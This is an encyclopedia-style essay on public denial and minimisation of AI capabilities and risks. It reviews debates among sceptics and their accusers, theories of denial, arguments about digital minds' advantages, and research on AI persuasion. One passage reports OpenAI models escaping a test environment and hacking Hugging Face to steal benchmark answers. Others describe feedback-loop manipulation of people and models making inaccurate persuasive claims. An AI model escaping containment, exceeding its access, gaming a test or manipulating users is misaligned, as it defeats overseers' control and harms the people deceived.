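# Public denial and minimisation of AI capabilities and risks

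## What denying and playing down AI mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that used to need human thought, such as translating, diagnosing an illness or writing software. Some scientists, journalists and technologists hold that AI can do much less than its makers advertise, that its progress is nearly over, or that its supposed dangers are imaginary. Others answer that these doubters refuse to accept plain evidence, and in 2025 several writers began to call this refusal "AI denialism". The charge is older than that term. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) traces his own use of "AI risk denier" to a 2015 paper.

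Capability here means what an AI system can do when someone tests or uses it, regardless of how it works internally. AI risk means harm that AI may cause, from today's errors and misuse to loss of human control or human extinction. A sceptic gives reasons for doubt and would change their mind if the evidence changed. A person in denial rejects a well-supported claim because it is unwelcome. A person who minimises admits that a capability or danger exists but presents it as smaller than the evidence supports. Yampolskiy distinguishes intellectual scepticism, aimed at finding the truth, from politicised scepticism, which has some other motive. These positions can look alike in writing. For example, "Chatbots cannot reason" might come from someone who has tested them, someone who finds the idea of a reasoning machine unbearable, or a lobbyist.

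### Language models, benchmarks and scaling

Most of the dispute is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Engineers train such a model on an enormous quantity of text by having it repeatedly predict the next word or fragment of a word. After each round of predictions, a procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the right continuation slightly more probable. Further training rewards answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. Both sides accept this description but disagree about what a system built this way has learned. The doubters' best-known phrase comes from a 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine word patterns by probability without understanding them.

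A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or fixing faults in real software, with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. Most of the numbers in the debate come from benchmarks, which have known weaknesses. A model may have been trained on text containing the questions, which inflates its score. Tasks that are well-defined enough to mark automatically may not closely resemble paid work. Once the best models answer nearly every question, the test no longer separates them and researchers write a harder one. Enthusiasts see this as progress, while doubters may see it as proof that the old test measured little.

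Scaling means building models with more internal numbers, more training text and more computing power. As these grow, the error in predicting text falls smoothly, roughly following a power law in which error is proportional to C^(−a), where C is the amount of computing and a is a small positive number. If a is 0.05, for example, ten times the computing multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent, and the next 11 per cent cut needs ten times as much again. People can therefore draw two different expectations from the curve, because improvement is predictable but each further step takes far more computing than the last. The curve also describes only prediction error, not which new abilities will appear at which point.

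### Four separate claims

Someone who calls AI "overhyped" may be doubting any of four things: what AI does now, what it will soon do, how much it will change the economy, and how dangerous it is. Each requires different evidence. A test can settle how a particular system performs on a particular task today, while forecasts for the next few years depend on trends and judgement.

Economic change depends on firms, laws and customers as much as on the machine. The political scientist Yascha Mounk uses medicine as an example in his 2025 essay *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*. He writes that studies suggest chatbots match the most skilled doctors at tasks such as diagnosis, but medical practice has changed little. He attributes this to strict regulation and to the profession's interest in not being replaced. Danger is a separate question, because it depends on who uses a system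 and whether anyone can control it. A very capable system might therefore do no harm, and even a crude one can do a great deal if a police force trusts it.

People combine the four claims in too many ways to be divided simply into believers and deniers. In December 2024 the technology writer Casey Newton sorted critics of AI into two camps, those who think it "real and dangerous" and those who think it "fake" and bad. Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education and considers himself a sceptic, replied in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* with eight groups, and a ninth place for the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who fitted several of them. He thought only one group, a "neo-Luddite wing" of commentators such as the journalist Ed Zitron, came close to Newton's second camp. The cognitive scientists on his list think language models are weak at reasoning, forming abstractions and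 solving unfamiliar problems, but many of them believe that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, is achievable by other means. Riley was describing his own allies, probably with some charity, and he wrote before the advances of 2025 and 2026. His list still shows how varied the doubts were at the time much better than a division in two.

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington and one of the AI industry's best-known critics, thinks AI has limited capabilities but does serious harm. She told the BBC that AI companies' warnings that their products may threaten humanity are "just part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she thinks such warnings draw attention away from environmental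 destruction and the exploitation of labour. An essay on Schneier on Security (2023), the blog of the security researcher Bruce Schneier, contrasted "doomsayers", who fear a catastrophe from powerful AI, with "reformers", who point to racist policing and to hiring software that marks down women's résumés. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, are the most eminent of those who fear catastrophe. Yampolskiy's catalogue of objections to AI risk includes the view that AI will be highly capable but safe, under the heading "Superintelligence is Benevolence". This objection accepts that AI could become superintelligent, meaning far better than the best human minds at nearly every kind of thinking, but denies that it would be dangerous.

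| What AI can do | How dangerous it is | Who or what combines them |
|---|---|---|
| Much less than its makers advertise | Real harm now, to workers and the environment among others | Bender |
| A great deal, and soon more | Very dangerous, perhaps to human survival | Hinton and Bengio |
| A great deal, perhaps more than any human | Little danger | The "benevolence" objection in Yampolskiy's catalogue |
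| Useful and powerful, within limits | Harm from particular uses, but no catastrophe | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, as Riley describes them |

Bender's position goes further than the table suggests. In a scholarly article published in *Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026, Bender (2026) argues that "AI" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist. Readers who reject that conclusion can still learn from it to ask which system, and what date, any statement about "AI" refers to.

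### Cohen's three kinds of denial

The standard analysis of denial comes from *States of Denial*, a book about atrocities by the sociologist Stanley Cohen (2001). Cohen asked how people respond to information too disturbing to absorb, and he distinguished denials by what the person denies.

Literal denial is asserting that something did not happen or is not true. An AI example would be an article that portrays chatbots as incapable of basic tasks that any reader could watch them perform. Mounk says such articles are common in the American press.

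In interpretive denial, a person admits a fact but gives it another meaning. Cohen's examples include officials who admit that civilians died but call the deaths "collateral damage". The phrase "stochastic parrot" can be used in this way, as when someone accepts that a chatbot wrote a program but says it was only pattern matching. Mounk answers that a machine that does in moments what took skilled people weeks will transform the world, however it does it. He is right about the consequences, but the phrase also expresses a scientific hypothesis about understanding, which a person can hold while accepting every test result. It becomes a denial of capability only when someone uses it to dismiss those results.

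In implicatory denial, a person accepts a fact and its usual meaning but rejects what should follow from them. For example, a passenger sees a mugging on the underground, knows what it is, and decides that it is someone else's business. Mounk gives an example about AI from his own life. He thinks the importance of AI is underrated but finds it hard to act on that belief, and he admits that most articles in *Persuasion*, the magazine he publishes, do not touch on the subject. Yampolskiy describes the same thing when he calls denial "frequently implicit", as with research groups that accept the danger of AI but carry on as before.

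A third sort of article that Mounk counts as denialism plays down AI's economic effect, and it fits none of the three kinds well. He concedes that the disruption of white-collar work was "so far conspicuous by its absence", as were the promised productivity gains. Someone who wrote in 2025 that these effects had not arrived therefore agreed with him about the facts but disagreed about the future.

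Cohen attached two cautions to his scheme, and both matter for AI. First, a denial may be true and made in good faith. Chatbots did invent quotations when people asked them to find half-remembered ones, as Mounk himself reports, and people who complained about this were not in denial. Second, calling "I didn't know" a denial assumes that the person did know, at some level. Cohen thought this was, strictly speaking, the only legitimate use of the word. By that standard, an accuser has to show both that the claim is well supported and that the doubter half-knows this. Opinion columns seldom give evidence of the second.

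### Denialism and the trouble with the word

Denial may be one person's passive state of mind. Denialism is something people do in public, with method. The usual account of it comes from two public-health writers, Pascal Diethelm and Martin McKee, who had the tobacco industry chiefly in view. Diethelm and McKee (2009), in *Denialism*, list five marks, some or all of which denialists use in a concerted way:

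- Conspiracy. The denialist explains agreement among scientists as a secret plot. Tobacco companies described research on smoking as the product of an "anti-smoking industry" run like a cartel.
- Fake experts. People with credentials but with views that contradict established knowledge speak for the cause, often while others attack the real experts. A Philip Morris executive developed a strategy for recruiting such scientists, whom the company called "Whitecoats".
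- Selectivity. The denialist cites isolated papers against the consensus, or the weakest papers in its favour. Campaigners against vaccination relied on a study of 12 children long after 10 of its 13 authors had retracted the suggested link between vaccine and autism.
- Impossible expectations. The denialist demands what research cannot deliver. In the early 1990s Philip Morris promoted a standard under which a finding would count as evidence of causation only if exposure more than doubled the odds of disease, which would have thrown out much of what doctors know about harmful exposures.
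- Misrepresentation and false logic. One example is the argument that passive smoking must cause either every disease on a list or none of them.

Counterparts are easy to find in arguments about AI. A writer who illustrates the weakness of AI with the mistakes of a two-year-old model is being selective, and one who will be impressed only by a machine that never errs has set an impossible expectation. Enthusiasts are selective too when they show only the one demonstration that worked. These marks are signs of bad arguing, and they amount to denialism only when the argument attacks an established conclusion. Diethelm and McKee make this condition explicit when they say that their cases all involve an overwhelming consensus among scientists. *What Is Denialism?* (2024), in which three researchers at Leipzig University reviewed 50 publications, found no agreed definition of the term. It proposes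 a definition with the same condition, in which denialism makes a question look open when well-founded agreement on the answer already exists.

Only the claim about what AI does now can readily meet that condition, and only for particular tasks. Yampolskiy asserts a broad consensus on AI risk, "in the AI Safety community, and beyond it", and cites open letters with thousands of signatures. The letters show that many people are worried, but not what share of the field agrees with them, and agreement among people who chose to work on AI safety is weak evidence of what everyone else thinks. Yampolskiy himself quotes a 2009 panel of the main American AI society that was "overall skeptical" of large-scale loss of control. He reserves "denial" for those who reject the risks of existing systems. He accepts "skepticism" as the reasonable word for doubts about future superintelligence, because the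 evidence is weaker and nobody can yet test such a system.

The comparison with tobacco has another flaw. Cigarette makers paid to create doubt about the harm their product did, and Yampolskiy reasonably sees a similar conflict of interest in AI companies that play down risk. But these companies mostly have a financial incentive to play up capability, since they gain when the public believes their AI is powerful.

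In Prospect's *Words that think for us* (2010), the philosopher Edward Skidelsky complained that accusing opponents of denial attacks their motives and leaves their argument unanswered. He traced the modern sense of the word to Freud, who used it for the refusal of a painful truth. "In denial" entered general use in the early 1990s, and "Holocaust denial" was the first political application, followed by denial of AIDS and global warming. Some people who make the accusation about AI openly accept the comparison with earlier cases. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, writes that liberals now treat the threat of AI exactly as the right treated climate change, and that "The deniers are us." His first example is a 2023 article in which the linguist Noam Chomsky called chatbots a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". That description may prove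 poor, but it is a thesis about the nature of thought, which makes it different in kind from rejecting a temperature record.

### The dispute from 2024 to 2026

Newton's essay of December 2024 made the quarrel among technology writers public, and Riley, Marcus and several others published rebuttals. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, a much-anticipated language model. Many users and commentators found it a smaller advance than they had been led to hope for. Some concluded that the gains from scaling were running out, while others pointed to continued improvement on benchmarks. Mounk's essay also appeared in 2025, and by 2 December Louis Rosenberg, the head of Unanimous AI, had published *The rise of AI denialism*, in which he attributes the public's doubts to grief over the possible loss of human mental supremacy.

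Critics of the label "AI denialism" replied in January 2026. On the 13th, Bender's *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026) rejected it as a way of dismissing opponents without hearing them out, and Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) objected that it smears thoughtful critics as mentally disordered. That autumn, AI systems resolved several open problems in mathematics.

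## The charge that sceptics are in denial

An early version of the accusation appears in Turing (1950), the paper in which Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, asked whether machines can think. He proposed replacing that question with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and tries to tell it from a person. He then answered the objections he expected, including one he called "heads in the sand", which holds that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful" and that we should therefore hope and believe they cannot. Turing wrote that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most of those who think about the matter, because people like to believe that humanity is superior to the rest of creation. He expected the feeling to be strong in intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people do and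 tend to base their belief in human superiority on it.

Instead of refuting this objection, Turing wrote that "consolation would be more appropriate" and suggested that people might look for it in the transmigration of souls. He added that those who hold the objection would probably not be interested in any criteria, meaning that no test result would change their minds.

Turing applied that diagnosis only to people who argue from dread. Others told him that a machine would never do some particular thing, such as have a sense of humour, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new. He thought most of these claims came from ordinary induction. A man has seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose, and concludes that all machines must be like that. He is generalising from a poor sample, not reacting out of fear, and a better machine might change his mind. Bregman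 suspects that many of today's sceptics tried ChatGPT in 2023, saw it write a bad limerick and gave up on it. He counts them among the deniers, but on Turing's account they are generalising from an old machine.

### Grief for human supremacy

Louis Rosenberg argues, in Big Think and in a guest article for VentureBeat, that sceptics are in denial purely out of dread. He writes that AI is "wildly more capable" than the vast majority of computer scientists predicted five years earlier, and cites Google's Gemini 3 as the latest leap at the time. He also points to surveys showing that businesses were investing more. Yet the public mood had soured, which Rosenberg traces to the reception of GPT-5. He thinks casual users judged the model by its surface flaws. Pundits and influencers then declared that scaling had "hit the wall", that the boom was a bubble, and that AI's output was "slop".

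Rosenberg argues that people believe this despite strong evidence because they are very disturbed by the prospect that humans may soon lose "cognitive supremacy", their place as the best thinkers on the planet. He finds the reaction understandable, since denial is the first stage of grief, and says that he too feels AI is getting too smart too fast. He calls the story of the bubble a "societal defense mechanism" and thinks it is dangerous because it leaves people unprepared for what is coming, above all AI agents with friendly faces that can read a person's emotions and use them to persuade.

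Rosenberg also responds to people who expect creativity to remain a human ability. He writes that models already generate content faster and with more variation than any individual. Some critics reply that true creativity needs an inner motive. Rosenberg sympathises but finds this argument circular, because it defines creativity by how humans experience it and ignores the quality, originality and usefulness of the work. He adds that nobody knows whether AI will develop drives of its own, and that creative jobs will suffer either way if it can match most professionals. He is right about the jobs, but his objection about circularity is weaker, since someone who values a poem as the expression of a person's life can admit that a machine wrote a better one and still want the human poem.

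Rosenberg's main argument is weakest where it moves from error to motive. Even if everything he says about capability is true and the public is wrong, that does not tell us why it is wrong. His own account of the casual users contains a more ordinary explanation, that they saw the flaws and missed the rest. Fortune's *Silicon Valley's tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026* (2025) offers others: worry about jobs, a data centre planned nearby, the suspicion that a few companies will keep the gains, or rent and illness that leave little attention for AI. Somebody with those worries may be cool towards AI without underestimating it. Rosenberg cites no survey or experiment on what drives the doubters. He also does not name them, as both Mind Matters and Bender complained, so readers cannot look up what the doubters wrote and see whether they had reasons.

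The diagnosis may also confirm itself. *AI denial is the real risk* (Busson and Jolie, 2026), the notes to a podcast interview with Rosenberg, describes AI denial as society's tendency to underestimate AI "as a way of avoiding an uncomfortable truth". Because this definition includes a motive, anyone who underestimates AI is assumed to be avoiding something. Applying the stages of grief to opinions about AI makes the problem worse. The psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross described these stages in 1969, after interviewing dying patients, as denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. On this scheme, a doubter is in denial, a furious artist has moved on to anger, a campaigner for limits is bargaining, and only those who agree have reached acceptance. Noema's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* extends the scheme to a whole culture mourning the belief that only humans are intelligent. But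 Kübler-Ross's patients had an illness that a doctor could confirm, whereas the loss of human cognitive supremacy was a forecast when Rosenberg wrote about it.

Rosenberg has a commercial interest in that forecast. According to Unanimous AI's company biography, *Louis Rosenberg, PhD*, he founded the firm in 2014 to amplify the intelligence of networked human groups, and its products include Thinkscape, a platform on which large groups deliberate. In a July 2026 press release, Unanimous AI (2026) recommended "Collective Superintelligence" of this kind as the "safer path". Big Think's page about him, *Louis Rosenberg*, gives his position at the company, but VentureBeat's author note omits it, directly above a description of the site's guest articles as "non-vested". He does not always promote AI, though. In a debate at a 2026 trade show, which one of the speakers recounts in Voices of VR's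 *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI and XR* (2026), he took the side against AI. His commercial interest is a reason to check his claims, but it does not refute them, just as the doubters' grief, if they felt any, would not refute theirs.

### Incompetent, a parrot, or unimportant

The writers Mounk counts as denialists call AI incompetent, a mere parrot or economically unimportant. They all remind him of someone in early nineteenth-century England who saw the first factories and thought they were one interesting development among many.

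Mounk considers calling AI incompetent the purest form of denialism, and unlike Rosenberg he names someone he accuses of it. The essayist Jia Tolentino wrote in *The New Yorker* that AI was "frankly gross" to her, and also that she had never used ChatGPT. Mounk replies with a joke about a circus acrobat who crosses a high wire on a unicycle, juggling torches and playing the violin, while a man in the audience grumbles that he is no Paganini. The joke fits critics who dwell on a handful of failures better than it fits Tolentino. In the passage Mounk quotes, she complains that AI disguises bias as neutrality, that it hallucinates (makes things up), and that it leaves its users lonelier and more dependent. Only the hallucinations concern competence, and Mounk partly agrees with her about those, so it is hard to find a capability that she denies, despite her clear disgust and inexperience.

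Mounk uses chess to argue against the view that language models are just parrots. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by calculating through an enormous number of possible continuations. A language model, Mounk writes, uses the games it has absorbed to predict which move feels right, which is closer to how Kasparov plays. Pattern-matching may therefore make AI more like us. Mounk admits that nobody is close to understanding either the human mind or ChatGPT, so the comparison cannot show that a model understands anything, but it does make it harder to dismiss what models do as "merely" pattern-matching.

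Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* provides the attributed quotations that Rosenberg left out. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". A piece in *The Nation*, a left-wing American magazine, says AI "knows" things only as a calculator knows that 2 plus 3 is 5. Such descriptions rely on words like "just" and "only", and the article compares them with the old argument that carbon dioxide cannot warm the planet because it makes up only 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere. That argument overlooks how carbon dioxide molecules absorb infrared radiation. Similarly, dismissing AI as only predicting the next word overlooks what a system has to learn to do that well. I think this is the best argument any of the accusers makes, because it identifies a bad inference and needs no theory about anybody's feelings.

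The same article also explains the doubt without relying much on denial. The researchers most optimistic about fast progress tended to leave for companies, which had the computing power, while the more sceptical ones stayed at universities. Readers on the left listen to universities and distrust companies, so they hear mostly one side. They had also just watched the technology industry promote cryptocurrencies for a decade or so. These readers are badly informed, and better information might be enough to change their minds.

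On economic impact, Mounk points out that the internet transformed the economy even though the dot-com bubble burst in 2000. He expects firms to be slowest to reorganise around a technology that comes from outside their industry, as AI usually does. Some economists expect new kinds of work to replace the old because they always have. Mounk responds with the example of Thomas Malthus, whose theory of population fitted history up to his own time and then failed. This is a fair warning about relying on past patterns, but it applies equally to the pattern of AI improvement. Mounk also says that whether new jobs will replace the old ones this time is "at best an open question", so an economist who thinks they will is making an uncertain prediction, not denying a fact. He nevertheless calls attempts to play down the AI revolution "little more than cope", slang for a comforting story, but offers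 no evidence that anyone finds it comforting.

### The floor and the ceiling

*The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, Casey Newton's December 2024 essay in Platformer, treats scepticism as a source of false comfort. Newton had come back from a conference in Berkeley struck by the distance between people who work on AI or study it, many of whom were frightened, and outside critics who held that it "is fake and sucks". As he reconstructs the critics' reasoning, language models only predict and do not grasp concepts as people do, and making them larger brings diminishing returns. The critics consider these limits permanent, so they think the companies will probably never earn back what they have spent. Their reasoning also implies, though they rarely say so, that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, if ever.

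Newton replies with figures on use and spending, and with a list of things AI had done that year, such as detecting tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice and piecing together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh. His record of failed objections is stronger evidence. Gary Marcus had published prompts that defeated OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3, but by 2023 GPT-4 answered all of them correctly. The blogger Scott Alexander had already described the cycle in 2022, in which a critic finds a trivial task that a new model fails, declares that the task needs true intelligence, sees a bigger model do it, and finds another task. Newton says such critics focus on AI's weakest abilities while engineers improve its strongest ones.

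Marcus told Newton that new models often train on the exact examples he publishes and still miss slight variations. Anyone can test that claim with fresh questions, so it is scepticism rather than denial, whether or not it is correct. Newton also concedes that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", so the best-known member of the "fake and sucks" camp does not quite hold its view.

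Bregman has since used the cycle to accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. In this account, they first said AI was a word-guessing program, then that it could mimic but never reason, then that no serious business used it, and then that businesses used it but the finances did not work. The sequence would be damning if one person had held each view in turn and never admitted a mistake, but Bregman assembles it from a whole movement, in which different people may have held different doubts all along.

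Newton's advice does not depend on any of this. He asks critics to spend some time planning for a world in which scaling keeps working. They can do that even if they think such a world is unlikely, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn.

The accusers' case became much stronger in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a benchmark. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, describes the replies he received on the social network Bluesky. Some users called the attack a marketing stunt. Others said that software has no intentions, or that the models had merely picked up the idea from hacker stories in their training text. Newton considers all these replies invitations to stop thinking. The marketing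 theory does come close to literal denial, since OpenAI failed to notice the attack for several days and law enforcement became involved. But Newton himself partly accepts the remarks about intention and training, which become evasive only when someone concludes from them that there is nothing to worry about.

Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, found the same reflex that September, writing in *The Nation*, which had also published the calculator comparison. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, and a vocal group of sceptics dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Futrelle remarks that nobody clearly explained how a man who attacks a company as he leaves is promoting it. Both cases involve a public event and a dismissal that failed to address it, which is more than Rosenberg or Mounk could show in 2025. It is still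 unknown how common the reflex is, because Newton's evidence was the replies to one journalist's posts and Futrelle's "surprisingly large subset" of progressive critics is an impression.

### From dislike to disbelief

People could also come to doubt AI's abilities without grieving. Those who dislike a thing often end up thinking it bad in every respect, so people who resent AI for threatening jobs and spoiling art may also decide that it is incapable. Businesses may then reinforce this belief. If customers hate talking to machines, a firm will keep AI away from them or install the cheapest model that can answer the phone. The public then meets mostly weak systems, which confirm its low opinion. Companies that exaggerate what their models can do give people another reason to discount good results. Eventually some may reject even a genuine demonstration, as social media users already do when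 they insist that real footage of Chinese humanoid robots is AI-generated.

People who fear a catastrophe from AI have particular reason to worry about this loop, because their argument assumes that AI can become very powerful. Few people will believe that AI might end the world if they think it cannot sort email. Politicians would then feel less pressure to regulate, and companies would feel less pressure to be careful.

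Unlike the grief theory, this one is fairly easy to test. Researchers could ask people what they think AI can do before and after a week with a strong model. For now it rests on anecdotes, and some robot videos really are computer-generated. Anthropic found in a survey that 70 per cent of Americans who do not use AI worry about job loss, against 54 per cent of those who use it at work every day. This fits the theory badly, because if little contact with AI bred contempt for its abilities, one would expect non-users to worry less. But people can fear losing their jobs to AI and still think little of its abilities. Doctorow, for example, expects bosses to replace productive workers with AI that cannot do their jobs.

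## Cognitive asymmetry between people and AI

Rosenberg's theory of grief rests on the premise that people are about to lose something real. He and several eminent researchers hold that AI will have a lasting mental advantage over any individual. This cognitive asymmetry may lie in speed, memory, exact copying, or the ability to read people without being read in return. Some of it follows from how computers work. Researchers ran large experiments in 2025 and 2026 to test whether a machine can use such advantages to persuade people.

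### The AI manipulation problem

*The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) bases its model of AI influence on control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system towards a target. A thermostat, for example, repeatedly measures the temperature of a house, compares it with the setting, and turns the heating up or down. In Rosenberg's model, a person takes the place of the house, and the setting is something a sponsor wants the person to buy or believe. An AI system tries to influence the person, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics and tries again. Rosenberg admits that we usually call this a conversation, and that every good salesperson does it. He thinks the danger lies in how lopsided the conversation with an AI would be.

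Rosenberg's fullest example, in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026), concerns glasses that blend computer-generated images into the wearer's view. While a man wearing them in a coffeehouse is looking elsewhere, the glasses add a couple to the next table. He thinks he is overhearing strangers when they start chatting about their new car. If his attention rises when they mention the engine, they go on to its performance, and if his attention fades when they praise the sound system, they drop the subject.

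An AI system trying to persuade someone may have a file on that person's interests, politics and past reactions, while the person knows nothing about the system. If it has a generated face, the face shows only what the software draws, so it won't reveal nervousness as a human salesman's might. The system can remember which arguments worked last time and return as a different character. It can also produce more facts than the person has time to check. The person may also defer to the system because they believe it is cleverer than they are, which Rosenberg expects to become common once AI attains what he calls "cognitive supremacy".

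For the same reason, Rosenberg rejects the idea that AI is just a tool. Apple co-founder Steve Jobs called the personal computer a bicycle for the mind, and a bicycle goes where its rider steers. In *AIs are not Jobsian bicycles of the mind*, Rosenberg (2026) argues that a wearable assistant also steers its wearer, and that the company supplying it may be steering both. He wants governments to ban AI agents from using such loops to talk users into anything they did not ask for help with, and to allow requested loops only in medicine, health and education.

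Engineers could plausibly build the machine described above, but the description doesn't show how well it would work. That depends on how much personal data, memory, emotional cues and the quantity of facts each add to persuasion.

### The arrival mind paradox

Rosenberg has a second argument, about AI with aims of its own. It goes back to *Arrival Mind* (2020), which his list of publications, *Writings*, describes as a "children's book for adults". He restated it in November 2023 in Imagining the Digital Future's *AI systems are being taught to master the game of humans*. He argues that people would be terrified if an alien species far more intelligent than we are were due to reach Earth within about 20 years. Paradoxically, they are less afraid of an equally intelligent mind built in a laboratory here. Rosenberg thinks they should be more afraid of it, because it will know our languages,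 habits and weaknesses from the moment it arrives. He also does not think that training on human data will make such a mind humane, since we are teaching AI "to know humans, not to be human".

He is right that familiarity with people would give an opponent an advantage. But the comparison leaves out the advantages that builders have over a mind they are building. They choose its training data, can test it before release, and own the computers it runs on. Nobody has those powers over an approaching spaceship. The aliens would also bring their own ships and bodies, while a new AI would have to get such things from us or through us.

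The paradox also applies only if the machine has a will. Rosenberg expected superintelligent and sentient AI by 2040, but he thought it would require new architectures rather than just larger versions of today's language models. In 2023 he agreed on this point with many of the cognitive scientists on Riley's list of sceptics.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports a bolder claim by Geoffrey Hinton, who said at a talk in New York that companies are creating beings who will become much more intelligent than people. Gary Marcus replied that they are creating "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of actual beings. If Marcus is right, the alien in Rosenberg's story has no will, but it still knows a great deal about people, and a sponsor or a government could give it a purpose. His objection therefore weakens the paradox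 much more than it weakens the manipulation problem.

### Speed, copying and shared learning

The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages of digital minds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that AI Impacts reprinted as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, while light travels at 300 million metres a second. Human working memory holds four or five items at a time.

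These figures compare components, so they do not mean that a computer thinks ten million times faster. The brain has nearly 100 billion neurons working in parallel, and Bostrom wrote that its total computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers. Component speed matters most when a task needs many steps in sequence, because the brain can complete only about a hundred of them in a second.

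The software advantages Bostrom lists are more distinctive. An owner can copy a program exactly, as often as the hardware allows, whereas every human expert has to be raised and trained from infancy. Copies with an identical goal avoid the internal conflicts of human organisations. They can also share memories, through a process Hinton has explained.

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the strengths of its internal connections. According to Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, thousands of copies can each study different data and work out how they would change every weight. They then average the changes. If n copies propose changes d₁, d₂ and so on up to dₙ to a weight w, all of them adopt

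w + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n.

Each copy has then learned something from data it never processed itself. People cannot share knowledge this way, because what a brain has learned depends on the peculiarities of that brain. They have to teach one another through words, which Hinton calls slow and painful. What a brain has learned also dies with it, whereas a network's weights can survive the loss of any machine that runs them.

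In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies of a network with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they average their weights. English carries roughly one bit per letter on a common estimate, so a 100-letter sentence carries about 100 bits, ten billion times fewer. The abstract of his 2025 lecture, University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, gives a lower figure for the advantage in sharing information, "millions of times". Neither ratio measures understanding, since many of those bits may encode tiny adjustments that make little difference. Averaging also works only between copies of the same network, and it happens during training. Companies normally fix a chatbot's weights before they release it, so what a customer teaches one copy does not reach the others right away.

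This example uses invented but reasonable numbers to illustrate the combined effect of speed and copying. An archive of one million documents of 1,000 words each contains a billion words. A person who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, covers 30 million words a year and would need about 33 years to finish. One copy of a model that processes 1,000 words a second without stopping would need about 12 days. A thousand copies working at once, with 1,000 documents each, would need less than 17 minutes.

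A thousand people could read the same archive in just over eight working days, but somebody would first have to find and pay them. For both people and copies of the model, reading the archive is easier than combining what each reader found. If two documents contradict each other, the chance that the same copy read both is only about one in a thousand, so the copies must exchange notes, and these leave things out, as people's notes do. The model still has an enormous advantage over a lone reader. But she can also rent the thousand copies, which gives her the advantage unless they are serving someone else.

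### What makes AI persuasive

Rosenberg's theory predicts that a system will persuade people better if it has information about them. The largest test so far only weakly supports this. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. They also varied several features of the AI in combination and estimated how much each one added to persuasion on average.

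| What the researchers changed | Average gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts changes of mind (downloadable models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.4 |

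The personal data included the participant's starting opinion and reasons and, in some versions, facts such as age and party. No method of using the data added as much as one point. Telling the model to give information raised the total effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, and each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. Some psychological techniques, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

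Giving more information did not make the models more accurate. When told to use facts, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, though, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. The most persuasive combination of all the methods would shift people's views by an estimated 15.9 points, and almost a third of its claims would be inaccurate.

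One of these results gives Rosenberg more support. To pick the replies, the researchers trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each possible answer would change the person's mind, given the conversation so far. The system then sent the highest-rated of at least 12 candidates. This is close to the feedback loop Rosenberg describes, though it used only text and no camera. It made a small downloadable model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. The gain was smaller in leading commercial models, averaging about 0.6 points.

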